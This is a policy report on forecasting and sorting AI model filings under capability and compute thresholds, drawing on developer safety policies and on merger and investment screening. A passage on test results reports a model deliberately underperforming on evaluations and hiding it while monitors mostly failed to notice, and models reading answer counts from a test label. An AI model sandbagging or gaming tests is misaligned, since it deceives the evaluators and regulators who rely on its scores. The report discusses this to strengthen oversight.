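Developers have to test a model to learn what it can do, so filings under a capability threshold are harder to forecast than filings under a compute threshold. No authority has published a count of capability filings. The nearest substitute is developers' declarations about their own models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies of twelve developers. These policies set capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them. None of the twelve developers is Chinese, so declarations will miss many developers of open-weight models (models anyone can download).

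### Who tests, which test, which score and when

Developers currently run most of the tests, and outside groups add some of their own. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the nonprofit SecureBio tested the model's biological knowledge, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested how easily people could monitor its reasoning. The institute ran short of time and did not complete its multi-step tests. A regulator that did all the testing itself would need early access to every model and many more staff than one that reads filings.

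The choice of test and score matters more than it might seem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, gives the cut-offs the company uses for biology. It rates a model "High" if the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. Four tests of laboratory know-how inform that rating, with cut-offs set by how well experts did:

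| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab protocols (108) | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Unwritten lab knowledge (60) | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (156) | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so it counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound on ability. Astra passed three of the four cut-offs when refusals counted as correct, and two when they didn't. A law that required a model to pass all four would not have covered Astra, although OpenAI treats the model as High. The cut-offs also depend on small groups of people. For the last test, OpenAI used the 80th percentile of 12 scientists, which is roughly the score of the third-best.

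The filing deadline also depends on which event triggers the duty to file. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its top level for cyber offense. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI confirmed the rating when it released the model on September 3. Under a two-week deadline like the EU's, the filing would have been due by August 21 if the duty began with the first announcement, and by September 17, two weeks after the release, if it began with the confirmed rating.

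A reporting duty that begins at release would also miss models that are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had developed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then its strongest, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

The rule also has to define what counts as one model. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic grouped its models into categories instead of listing each one, because some categories contain so many. The categories included a version with extra training for government users, models that customers had fine-tuned, and internal research models. If each of these models needed its own filing, the number of filings could be many times the number of public releases.

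### What developers have declared

Anthropic and OpenAI have declared levels similar enough to compare. Anthropic's lower threshold for biology and chemistry, which it now calls CB-1, covers models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. That is close to OpenAI's High level.

| Developer | Level | First model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1, biology and chemistry | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 |
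| OpenAI | High, biology and chemistry | ChatGPT agent | July 2025 |
| OpenAI | High, cybersecurity | GPT-5.3 Codex | By March 2026 |
| OpenAI | Critical, cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra | August–September 2026 |

The first two entries were precautions. Anthropic introduced the stronger safeguards with Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025), and later explained that it had not determined that the model passed the threshold but could not clearly rule it out. OpenAI also had no definitive evidence that its model passed, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. The date for GPT-5.3 Codex comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, building on the approach for Codex.

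Anthropic (2026) lists its releases and safety findings through October 2, 2026. The company released 16 models after Opus 4, counting each of the two pairs that differ only in their safeguards (Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1) as one model. Fifteen of the 16 have the CB-1 label or its predecessor. The exception is Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from October 2025. Including Opus 4, Anthropic released eight labeled models in the first 12 months and eight more in the next five.

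Over the same period, OpenAI rated at least seven models High in biology, cybersecurity or both, and rated Astra Critical. The High models include ChatGPT agent, Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the main reasoning model in the *GPT-5 System Card* and all three models in the *GPT-5.6 System Card*.

Together the companies released at least 24 labeled models from May 2025 to early October 2026, but they reached a new level only four times. If a law had required a filing for each labeled release, the companies would have made at least 17 filings in the first nine months of 2026, a rate of about 23 a year. If it had required one only when a developer first reached a level, they would have made two in those nine months. A regulator therefore has to settle which releases require a filing before it forecasts the number of filings.

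The figure of 23 is a minimum because it leaves out Google, which reports against its own "critical capability levels". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes these levels in four areas. Google added a set of "tracked" levels in April 2026. If Google had as many covered releases as OpenAI, the yearly figure would be about 31.

The labels also leave out some capabilities. In 2025 Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for cyber offense. In April 2026 the company gave only a small group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic said its policy had not required this restriction. A law that relied on each company's own cyber levels might have covered OpenAI's models and missed Mythos Preview.

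### Whether later models stay above the line

The 15 cases out of 16 are not separate measurements, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that a developer's models stay above a fixed level once one of them has reached it. Anthropic usually labels a new model by comparing it with earlier ones. It tested Haiku 5.5 for CB-1 with automated tests only, without the human experts it uses for its leading models, and it concedes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold.

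Individual test scores are less stable than labels. On one of SecureBio's biology tests, Astra scored 61.6%, below the 67.6% of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If the law relied on the developer's overall judgment, a regulator could assume that nearly every later flagship would need a filing. A law that set a fixed score on a single test would produce fewer filings and could exclude a newer model while covering an older one.

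Smaller models cross the threshold later than the flagships. Anthropic released its mid-sized Sonnet 4 together with its flagship Opus 4 but judged only Opus 4 to be above the threshold. Four months later, it judged Sonnet 4.5 above it too. Its small Haiku models were still below in October 2025 and above a year later, so they crossed between five and 17 months after Opus 4.

The height of the threshold affects the count more than any of this. Anthropic's second level, CB-2, covers help with developing new kinds of weapons, which normally takes rare expertise. By October 2026 none of its released models had reached that level, and OpenAI had rated no model Critical in biology. A rule set at the upper level would have produced no biology filings from either company, while a cyber offense rule at the same level would have produced at least one, for Astra.

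### How quickly other developers follow

Open-weight models reach the same general ability some months later. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology when it released the model, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index eight months later. The same lag would put an open-weight model at Astra's level around May 2027. This estimate is rough because the index measures general ability, and a model can equal another overall while being weaker at biology or hacking. A filing about an open-weight model may be more urgent, since the developer cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

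A simple projection adds up each developer's releases after it crosses the threshold:

> filings in a year = sum over developers of (releases a year above the threshold × share of the year after crossing)

Suppose three leading developers cross the threshold on the first day. Each releases eight covered models in the first year and 16 in the second, close to Anthropic's record. Six other developers cross it later, and each releases four covered models a year.

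| Lag for the other six | Filings, year 1 | Filings, year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40 | 72 |
| 8 months | 32 | 72 |
| 16 months | 24 | 64 |

With an eight-month lag, the six followers are above the threshold for a third of the first year, so they add 6 × 4 × ⅓ = 8 filings to the leaders' 24. By the second year the lag hardly matters, and the pace of releases matters much more. If the leaders stayed at eight releases each per year, the second-year total would be 48 filings instead of 72.

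The number of filings depends even more on what the law counts. If each large training run led to four releases and the law counted runs, as the EU does, an eight-month lag would produce 8 filings in the first year and 18 in the second, instead of 32 and 72. If the law counted only the first time each developer crossed the threshold, there would be nine filings in the first year and none in the second. For comparison, the median compute forecast was 40 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2027.

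### The European duty to forecast

European regulators may be able to use developers' own estimates of when their models will cross capability thresholds. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI (2025)* requires signatories to define risk tiers for their models. Measure 1.1 of its safety chapter also requires them to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. Signatories include these estimates in the safety frameworks they give to the AI Office. METR (2025) has published a template that links each clause of a framework to the Code or to California's law, so some developers may use one document for both.

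The Office could estimate the number of crossings by adding up the probabilities. Suppose five developers put their chances of passing their next tier within a year at 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%. The expected number of crossings is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.1. If a developer crosses halfway through the year on average and releases 12 covered models a year, each crossing brings about six filings before the year ends, for a total of about 13. The first filing after each crossing is the most likely to need an in-depth review, so the Office would plan for about two such reviews.

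The regulator should also plan for a wide range around that number. The leading developers tend to advance together (Anthropic and OpenAI declared their first biology levels two months apart), so a year with no crossings and a year with four or five are both more likely than if the five crossings were independent. With independent crossings, the chance of none would be about 3%.

The forecasts may also come too late to help with hiring, because an authority cannot recruit and train a biologist in four weeks. OpenAI described its preparations for High biology capability in June 2025 and released ChatGPT agent a month later. Its decision that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability came four weeks before release, after only a few days of test results.

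A developer might also prefer to forecast a late date because that delays scrutiny. The Office can check for this by keeping old forecasts and comparing them with what happened, and by comparing developers with each other. If one company has already passed a tier and a close rival expects to need three more years, the rival should have to explain why its lag is so much longer than usual.

### Whether a test result can carry a legal duty

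Tests become less useful over time. OpenAI thinks two of its four High biology tests may be saturated, meaning that models score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. It is also retiring two of its tests for the Critical level. In one, unfinished versions of the model had worked out from a label in the test software how many answers were correct.

Saturation does little harm at a threshold that nearly every leading model has already passed, because their developers would have to file either way. It is a serious problem at the next threshold up. Claude Opus 4.6 maxed out most of the automated tests that Anthropic had used to show that a model could not automate AI research. Anthropic then surveyed 16 of its researchers, and none believed the model could replace an entry-level colleague within three months. They may well have been right, but a survey of a company's staff is a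 poor basis for a legal duty. Anthropic has written that ruling out this threshold requires assessments "more subjective than we would like". A law would do better to define the ability and let the authority name the tests in guidance that it can update every year.

A model could also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on tests and hide it, the company's monitors mostly failed to notice, and OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch such behavior reliably. Because the model was following instructions, the result is evidence that it can do this, not that it tends to. Still, a low score is weaker evidence than it used to be that a model lacks a capability. Testers can partly compensate by using versions of the model without refusal training, and by rechecking any model that does far worse on dangerous tasks than its general ability would predict. The law can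 also put the burden of proof on developers by requiring a filing whenever they cannot rule out that a model has the capability. Anthropic and OpenAI already apply that standard to themselves.

A harder objection is that companies grade their own models. So far they have tended to declare that a model has reached a capability level, often without firm evidence. But a company that does so today mostly takes on duties that it wrote itself and can rewrite. If the same declaration led to filings, fees and possible fines, companies would have less incentive to make it, and the record since May 2025 would overstate how many declarations a legal rule would produce. The authority could have outside testers rerun a sample of the tests, especially for models that developers place just below the threshold.

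Combining compute and capability thresholds answers part of this. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that the EU's AI Act covers models with high-impact capabilities but leaves unclear which models anyone has to evaluate. He expects the Act's 10^25 FLOP line to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it provides an actual cutoff. A law could explicitly require a capability test for every model above a compute threshold, and a full filing only for models that reach the capability threshold or that the developer cannot show fall below it.

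A capability threshold as low as CB-1 would remove few filings at the second stage. If the 40 models forecast for 2027 met it at Anthropic's rate of 15 in 16, about 38 would remain, although smaller developers' models would probably meet it less often. A CB-2 threshold might leave none.

The compute threshold would also have to be low enough to include highly capable models. Epoch AI's estimate, which is uncertain, puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro just under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is right, a filter at that level would exempt from testing a model with about the same general ability as one that OpenAI treated as High eight months earlier.

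## Sorting filings and the cost of false alarms

A compute or capability threshold will bring in models that turn out to need no action, and an authority has to find the few that do. Merger and investment authorities already do this kind of sorting, with these results in their latest years:

| Regime and year | Filings | Examined in depth | Blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mergers, fiscal year 2025 | 2,006 deals | 2.1% | 0.8% |
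| EU mergers, 2025 | 384 | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Australian mergers, year to June 2026 | 444 | 1.6% | At least 0.5% |
| UK investment screening, 2025–26 | 1,324 | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| US investment screening (CFIUS), 2025 | 274 deals | 28–42% | About 9% |

The filing totals are official counts, apart from the law firm's estimate of 274 distinct CFIUS deals. The percentages are this report's own calculations, most of which divide by the number of cases decided. CFIUS is unusual because most of its filings are voluntary.

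In the EU row, more deals changed than went to in-depth review. According to the European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026), officials adopted 325 merger decisions that year, approving nine deals subject to commitments (changes the companies promised to make) and prohibiting none. But only two in-depth (second-phase) investigations ended in 2025, according to Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review*, so the companies in at least seven of the nine deals must have agreed to changes in the first phase. Such first-phase cases took 11.9 months on average. An AI authority that measures escalation by legal stage could undercount in the same way, so it should also record the hours each case takes.

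### What the other filings achieve

A filing requirement has benefits beyond the 2 to 4% of filings that are escalated, because it also deters some cases from arising. Wollmann estimates that there were about 324 additional horizontal mergers a year after the 2001 exemption, while the agencies had blocked an average of 13 mergers a year before it. Many of the 324 were probably harmless, but the comparison suggests that a duty to file can prevent far more deals than an authority blocks.

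Deterrence is harder to predict for AI. A developer is unlikely to cancel a training run just because it has to report a compute figure, but it might change its plans if the filing also had to describe its safeguards or dangerous test results.

Filings also inform the authority. Gina Cass-Gottlieb, who chairs the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), credits the country's new filing rules with improving its understanding of consolidation in different sectors, according to Insurance News' *Watchdog hails 'positive start' to new M&A regime*. One chain of veterinary clinics, Vets Central, asked the ACCC nine times to excuse a purchase from full notification. The ACCC agreed eight times but refused the ninth request, sent that deal to in-depth review and is considering the combined effect of the chain's purchases over three years. An authority needs a record of purchases to see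 a pattern among those that look harmless one at a time. Compute filings would show an AI authority how quickly training runs are growing, which it needs to know when it revises its threshold.

Companies value the reassurance too, which is why most short-form filings to CFIUS are voluntary. A notification under the EU's AI Act brings no clearance, so developers have no similar reason to welcome it.

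### What a false alarm costs

The first argument against broad filing rules is the time companies spend on them. At the FTC's estimate of 37 hours for its old form, the 3,851 American merger filings of fiscal year 2025 would have taken about 142,000 hours, or 8,900 hours for each of the 16 reported deals that led to enforcement action. At 105 hours for the longer form that applied for most of the year, the total would be about 25,000 hours for each of those deals.

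Fees add at least $70 million a year to companies' costs, at the current minimum of $35,000 a deal. They are not an extra cost to the economy because they help pay for the review, so counting both the fees and the authority's budget would count part of the same expense twice.

Merger review delays many deals briefly and a few for much longer. Most American deals wait no more than 30 days, while the two second-phase investigations that the European Commission finished in 2025 lasted 15.5 months on average. Official review times also exclude preparation. In Australia, Katdare, Zotova and colleagues (2026) report in *The Lookback* that clients face long preparation times, wide-ranging information requests and higher costs, even though the ACCC clears over 90% of deals.

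Publicity can also harm companies that file. The ACCC must publish a filing within one business day, and Squire Patton Boggs' *Inside Australia's mandatory merger regime* (2026) warns that rivals can use the register to learn a company's strategy or raise objections that slow a deal. An AI register that listed planned training runs would raise the same concern.

For developers in the EU, filing is probably the smallest cost of a false alarm. Meeting the duties of a systemic-risk developer while the Commission considers a rebuttal costs more, so the total cost depends mostly on how quickly the Commission corrects the error.

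### Sorting by checklist: the EU's simplified merger procedure

The European Commission has sorted mergers by checklist since 2000. Deals that fit certain categories, mostly defined by low market shares, get a shorter form and no full market investigation. Sanchez Carrillo, Vanhollebeke and colleagues (2023), in *The 2023 Merger Simplification Package*, explain that the Commission does this because more than 90% of notified mergers raise no competition concerns. Officials usually decide a simplified case around the 16th working day, and an ordinary case cleared without conditions around the 25th. Including the talks before filing, the simplified route is more than five weeks shorter.

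In 2013 the Commission widened the categories. For mergers between competitors, for example, it raised the limit on combined market share from 15% to 20%. Its evaluation found that the change cut the number of questions companies had to answer by 46% and saved the Commission about 5,500 working days in all. The evaluation also found no loss of effectiveness, though the Commission was judging its own procedure, and a harmful merger that it cleared too quickly may never be discovered.

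A further reform, which took effect on September 1, 2023, added two categories and turned the short form into mostly tick-boxes and tables. It also gave officials discretion to grant simplified treatment to companies just outside the limits that ask for it, such as those with a combined share of 20 to 25%, and to refuse it to a deal inside the limits if the form shows a warning sign. Warning signs include a merger involving an important innovator, or one that leaves fewer than three competitors with market shares above 5%. Companies can file deals with no overlap through a "super-simplified" route, without prior talks.

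The Commission expected the reform to raise the share of simplified cases to at least 80%. *EU examined 90 percent of notified M&A under streamlined process, says enforcer* (Hirst, 2025) reports that the share rose from 76% of notified mergers in 2023 to 90% in 2024. The 2024 share was slightly lower when counted by decisions, at 351 of 398 (88%), according to Agence Europe's *European Commission reports on rigorous enforcement of its policy*. It was 88% again in 2025. The 2023 figure includes four months under the reform, so the comparison may understate the reform's effect, though a change in the mix of deals could also explain some of the rise.

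Problems are fairly common in the smaller group of cases that follow the normal procedure. In 2025, nine of about 39 such decisions (23%) ended with commitments, compared with eight of 47 (17%) in 2024.

Even a simplified filing can be long. Sanchez Carrillo and colleagues estimate that electronic filing spares companies from printing 2,000 to 3,000 pages per simplified case, and up to 20,000 for others. A filing labeled "simplified" may still take a lot of work, so an AI authority should measure that work before promising developers a light process.

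### Sorting by application: Australia's first year

Until 2026, companies could choose whether to tell Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, about a merger. Since January 1, 2026, they must notify it of deals above set thresholds and wait for approval. The first phase lasts up to 30 business days, and the few deals that raise serious concerns go to a second phase of up to 90 more business days. A company that thinks its deal is harmless can instead submit a short application for a waiver, which excuses it from notifying.

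The government published a forecast and a cost for each type of review in the Australian Treasury's *Merger Reform* (2025). The forecast for the year to June 2026 included six months of voluntary filing, and the counts come from Australian Competition Law's *ACCC publishes FY25/26 data on the new merger control regime*:

| Year to June 2026 | Official forecast | Count | Forecast cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
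| Waiver applications | 50 | 286 | A$8,300 |
| Notifications | 201 | 158 | A$56,800 |
| Second-phase reviews | 8.5 | 6 | A$952,000 |

Filings were 77% above the forecast because companies sent almost six times as many waiver applications as expected, but the total work was probably below forecast. Multiplying the number of filings of each type by its official cost gives A$17.1 million, compared with A$19.9 million for the forecast numbers. Officials estimated these costs before the system started, but the calculation shows why planners should forecast each type of filing separately. A planner who hired in proportion to total filings would have hired far too many people.

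Cheaper filings also bring in less money. Brattle's *Your Local Experts in Merger Analysis* estimates that from January through June 2026 the ACCC recovered about A$5 million less in fees than forecast. The fees go into general government revenue, so the shortfall does not directly cut the ACCC's budget. An AI authority funded by its fees would have a reason to keep developers on the long form.

The ACCC granted 233 of the 247 waivers it had decided by the end of June, according to JWS's *The Lookback* (2026), and refused 14. The formula from the CFIUS section gives the average work per application. A waiver takes about 15% of the cost of a first-phase review, and at most 6% of applicants then have to notify as well:

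> average work = 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21 of a full notification

The saving is about 79%, compared with 54% in the CFIUS example, where 26% of companies had to file twice. The difference is probably due to which companies use each form. The ACCC reserves waivers for deals that plainly raise no concerns and decides them on the documents alone, without asking the companies questions.

MinterEllison's *Chaos or calm* reported that waivers and full notifications were about equal in number after two months, because the risk of a refusal led some companies to notify "just for 'certainty'". By June waivers outnumbered notifications by almost two to one. On fees alone, applying for a waiver first makes sense unless the chance of refusal is above about 85%, though a refusal can add up to three weeks.

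The ACCC made 92% of its decisions within 20 business days, while officials had expected to clear about 80% of mergers within 15 to 20. The law firm G+T counts 345 waivers and first-phase approvals among 362 finished cases. The 20 days again exclude the talks companies hold with the ACCC before they notify, which take a median of 12 business days.

Filings to the ACCC rose 73%, from 158 in the first quarter of 2026 to 273 in the second. JWS links the increase to new thresholds that took effect on April 1. At the second quarter's pace, the ACCC would receive about 1,090 filings a year, compared with an official forecast of 435 waivers and notifications for 2026–27. JWS sees no sign that the ACCC is short of staff, because average clearance times have not changed. But the ACCC took an average of 17 business days to refuse a waiver in the second quarter, up from about 10, and G+T says that recent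 waivers have taken longer because of the volume.

If the ACCC does not decide in time, a notified deal is approved automatically unless the deadline has been extended, whereas a waiver application fails after 25 business days, according to the ACCC's *Merger notification waivers* (2025). This is sensible because a missed deadline on a waiver application leads to a closer look, so an overloaded regulator does not accidentally exempt risky deals from review.

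Penalties also affect the number of filings. A deal that should have been notified and wasn't is currently void, as in Britain. The government has proposed making such deals void only if the ACCC obtains a court order, which G+T expects to reassure companies with borderline cases. Unclear definitions, by contrast, encourage more filings. Mallesons' *Merger reform one quarter in* argues that the rules on joint control use a concept from public takeovers that does not suit private deals.

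### Sorting by filer or sector

An authority can also set different rules for filers or sectors it considers risky. Large Australian supermarkets must notify certain purchases and leases of land even when the deals fall below the ordinary thresholds. The first deal the ACCC blocked under the new system was a plan by the supermarket chain Coles to lease a vacant site in the remote town of Kalgoorlie. G+T thinks companies would probably not have notified such a lease under the old system. Coles is challenging the decision, so it is too early to treat the case as a proven success for targeting.

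The same rules can exempt everyone else. In October 2025 the Australian Treasury (2025) announced exemptions for ordinary-course purchases of interests in land, unless a targeted duty applied.

Past cases can help a regulator decide which filings deserve attention, but only if there are enough of them. The British call-in rate of 2.4% for synthetic biology is weak evidence of low risk because it comes from one call-in among 42 filings, and a second would have doubled it. An AI authority with 40 filings a year will need years to collect enough cases to calculate reliable scores, and until then it will have to rely on judgment about which features matter.

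Scores based on the developer are also unreliable because a company with a good record may release an unusually dangerous model, and a new company has no record. Officials could reasonably use the developer's history to decide how soon to read a filing, but they should use the model's features to decide whether it gets a full review.

### What the base rate does to a screen

Suppose an authority receives 100 filings, of which three need action. Its first screen catches 90% of those that need action and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 2.7 of the three (0.90 × 3) and 9.7 of the other 97 (0.10 × 97). The table also shows a screen that wrongly flags 30% of the harmless filings. The hours in the table are based on the invented figures from the first section, 50 for intake and 1,000 for an in-depth review.

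| Per 100 filings | 10% wrongly flagged | 30% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cases needing action that the screen catches | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Harmless filings that it flags | 9.7 | 29.1 |
| In-depth reviews | 12.4 | 31.8 |
| Share of reviews that find a real problem | 22% | 8% |
| Cases needing action that it misses | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hours of work | 17,400 | 36,800 |

Most flagged filings are harmless even with the better screen, because there are 32 harmless filings for every one that needs action. The less precise screen more than doubles the work and catches no more of the filings that need action. The better screen's results resemble those of EU merger control in 2025, when 12% of decisions followed the normal procedure and 23% of those led to a change.

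Missing an average of 0.3 cases means a 27% chance of missing at least one of the three. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm a missed case would do. If the authority could catch 99% of the dangerous cases by accepting the higher rate of false flags, it would do about 32.1 reviews instead of 12.4 and catch 0.27 more cases on average. That is one more case for every 73 extra reviews, or 73,000 hours at 1,000 hours per review. That much staff time would be hard to justify for an ordinary merger, but it could be well worthwhile if the missed case were a model that helped someone make a biological weapon.

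Real authorities seem to flag fewer harmless cases than either screen. Assuming that every enforcement action followed an in-depth review, American agencies reviewed in depth about 1% of the deals that needed no action in fiscal year 2025, and the British government about 4% in 2025–26. But the share of harmful cases they catch is unknown, and a strict screen can look efficient simply because it misses more of them.

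Checking a random sample of cleared filings would rarely find a missed case. With the better screen, 87.6 filings go unflagged and 0.3 of them need action, so officials who re-examined five each year would find a missed case about once every 58 years. Regulators can check their decisions on AI models better than those on mergers, because testers can run new tests on every released model and compare the results with the original decision, while a merger authority can't repeat a merger.

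### Compute as the first screen

In AI regulation, a compute threshold is usually the first screen, applied before an official reads any filing. Heim and Koessler want compute used only as an initial filter, but they would let some precautions start at the threshold if the authority can lift those that prove unnecessary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also treats compute as a filter and adds that the law needs a way to update the threshold.

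The argument for compute is that developers can't easily cheat it. With a given design and training method, using less compute generally produces a less capable model. A developer that trains below the threshold to avoid filing therefore usually gives up some of the capability that would have made the model a concern.

The weakness is that designs and methods change. Heim and Koessler report that improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. With a 20-fold gain, a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP could perform like an unimproved one trained with 10^25. Adding the compute used for these improvements to the total, as the EU does, would not catch such a gain, because fine-tuning typically used only about 1% as much compute as the main run when they wrote in 2024. Developers have since used far more compute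 for reinforcement learning, so including it in the total matters more now than their paper suggests.

Distillation creates a larger gap, because the EU does not count the compute that trained the parent model. Specialized models such as MegaSyn also fall outside the reporting thresholds, and the near miss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggests that general-purpose models can too.

Heim and Koessler also respond to Hooker, who in 2024 questioned whether compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. They reply that this misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which is a first filter and need not be precise. Their reply is convincing for false positives, which a later stage can correct, but much weaker for false negatives, because a model that is never reported never reaches that stage.

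The catch rates of the compute threshold and the officials' review multiply. If one in five dangerous models falls below the threshold, and officials catch 90% of those filed, the system catches 72% of dangerous models (0.80 × 0.90). Perfect review would raise that only to 80%. Spending on better reviews therefore cannot replace a way of finding models below the threshold, such as the Commission's power to designate them or regular disclosure by a sample of smaller developers.

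### Four ways to reduce false alarms

Lawmakers can raise the threshold, add a financial test, let developers argue their case, or ask for less information at first. The table applies each option to the 40 new models above 10^25 FLOP that Kumar and Manning's forecast implies for 2027.

| Remedy | Filings removed | Main risk | Effect on the authority's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP | 17 | Misses capable models with less compute | Less intake |
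| Exempt all but the three largest developers | About 17 | Misses risky models from small companies | Less intake, plus checks on company size |
| Let developers rebut the presumption | 0 | Officials accept a wrong argument | More, unless rebuttals are short |
| Start with a light form | 0 | Developers leave out warning signs | Less, if few need the long form |

Raising the threshold is the simplest option. Heim and Koessler support it on the grounds that models just above the line may prove harmless and that cheaper computing will bring in ever smaller companies, though they also see more efficient training as a reason to lower it. Raising it now could exclude risky models. If Epoch AI's compute estimate is right, a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High risk in biology.

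A revenue test protects small companies, but it has a limited effect on the number of filings because the largest developers make most of the models. Exempting every developer except OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a much broader exemption than any existing law allows, would have removed 14 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list, or 42%. The same share of 40 is about 17. Exempting smaller developers could also remove some of the most urgent filings, which cover models that anyone can download. The state laws in force or about to take effect avoid part of this problem by still requiring release and incident reports from developers below $500 million in revenue.

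California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used the cost of training instead. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and versions fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. As computing gets cheaper, a cost test raises the compute threshold each year without a vote by the legislature. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If computing became 1.3 times cheaper each year, as Epoch AI assumes, the same sum would buy about 5 × 10^26 FLOP after five years.

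Rebuttals require the developer, who knows the model best, to prove a false alarm. But if ten of the 40 filings came with rebuttals that each took 200 hours to answer, they would add 2,000 hours, as much as the intake of all 40 filings at 50 hours each. Australia's waiver works on the same idea but takes less staff time, because officials decide on the documents alone and an undecided application fails. The EU could adopt similar limits for its rebuttals, though developers refused by default would need an easy way to try again.

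The EU's notification form for AI models is already light, but it requires mainly a compute figure, so it does little to sort filings. A few tick-box questions, like the warning signs on the merger form, would help more. They could cover whether the model learned from a larger model's outputs, whether the developer plans to release its parameters, whether the training data include biological sequences, and how it scored on tests of dangerous abilities. The number of users could be added after release, when it is known. Heim and Koessler suggest it as a second measure for finding the most widely used models.

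A light form saves much work only if most filings are harmless. At Australia's cost ratio, where a short form counts as 0.15 of a long one, it would save about 79% with a refusal rate of 6%, and 35% if half the developers also had to send the long form. If the authority required a long form for every model at Anthropic's lower biology threshold, CB-1, and other developers' models met it as often as Anthropic's (15 in 16), the average work would be 0.15 + 0.94 = 1.09 of a long form, 9% more than with no short form. In that case, the authority should ask leading developers for the full filing at once.

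## How many staff an AI oversight body would need

A planner can estimate the size of an AI authority by dividing the staff of existing authorities by the cases they handle, or by estimating the hours each task in the workload formula takes and adding them up. For 40 filings a year, the ratio in American merger control gives about ten people, and the formula gives about 27 under the assumptions below. Proposed staffing for the EU's AI Office is much higher, at 100 to 200 people.

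### Staff per case at existing authorities

The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* allots 17 full-time equivalents (FTE) to the Premerger Notification Office, 224 to merger enforcement and nine to merger compliance. The notification office also runs the filing program for the DOJ. In fiscal year 2025 companies reported 2,006 deals, or 118 for each person in the office. At 1,500 hours a person a year, that is 17 × 1,500 ÷ 2,006, or about 13 hours per deal. This covers only administrative work, and attorneys elsewhere in both agencies also read the forms.

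The DOJ's figures are harder to use because the Antitrust Division's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* requests 776 positions, including 434 attorneys, without separating those that handle mergers from those that handle criminal cases and monopoly lawsuits. If the DOJ has as many merger staff as the FTC, the two agencies together have about 480, or one person for every four deals.

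The Treasury had 123 full-time-equivalent staff working on CFIUS in fiscal year 2025 and has funding for 138 in 2026, according to the Treasury Department's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. That is about one person for every two deals. The true number of deals per person is lower, because staff at the eight other agencies that vote on the committee also work on its cases. The Treasury staff also monitor mitigation agreements and look for deals that nobody filed.

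Britain does not appear to publish a headcount for its Investment Security Unit, but the 2020 impact assessment allows a rough estimate. At its costs for screening and for standard in-depth reviews, the 1,324 filings and 60 call-ins of 2025–26 would have cost £4.6 million to £9.8 million. Assuming one employee costs £80,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for 57 to 122 people.

| Authority | Staff | Cases in a year (official counts unless marked) | Cases per person |
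|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Premerger Notification Office | 17 (budget) | 2,006 deals | 118 |
| FTC and DOJ merger staff | About 480 (part assumed) | 2,006 deals | 4 |
| British Investment Security Unit | 57–122 (estimated from costs) | 1,324 filings | 11–23 |
| Treasury's CFIUS staff | 123 (actual) | 274 deals (law firm's estimate) | 2 |

The ratios differ mainly because the authorities do different work after they receive a filing. CFIUS investigates a far larger share of its deals than the merger agencies do, and it stays responsible for some of them for years. An AI authority that supervises models after release would resemble CFIUS more than the FTC.

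The CFIUS budget also shows why a regulator should not plan its staffing from filings alone. The number of Treasury staff paid from a dedicated CFIUS fund rose from 34 in fiscal year 2022 to 69 in fiscal year 2025, while declarations fell from 154 in calendar year 2022 to 140 in calendar year 2025. The Treasury Department attributes the staff growth to the wider duties that Congress created in 2018.

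### The bodies that already oversee AI

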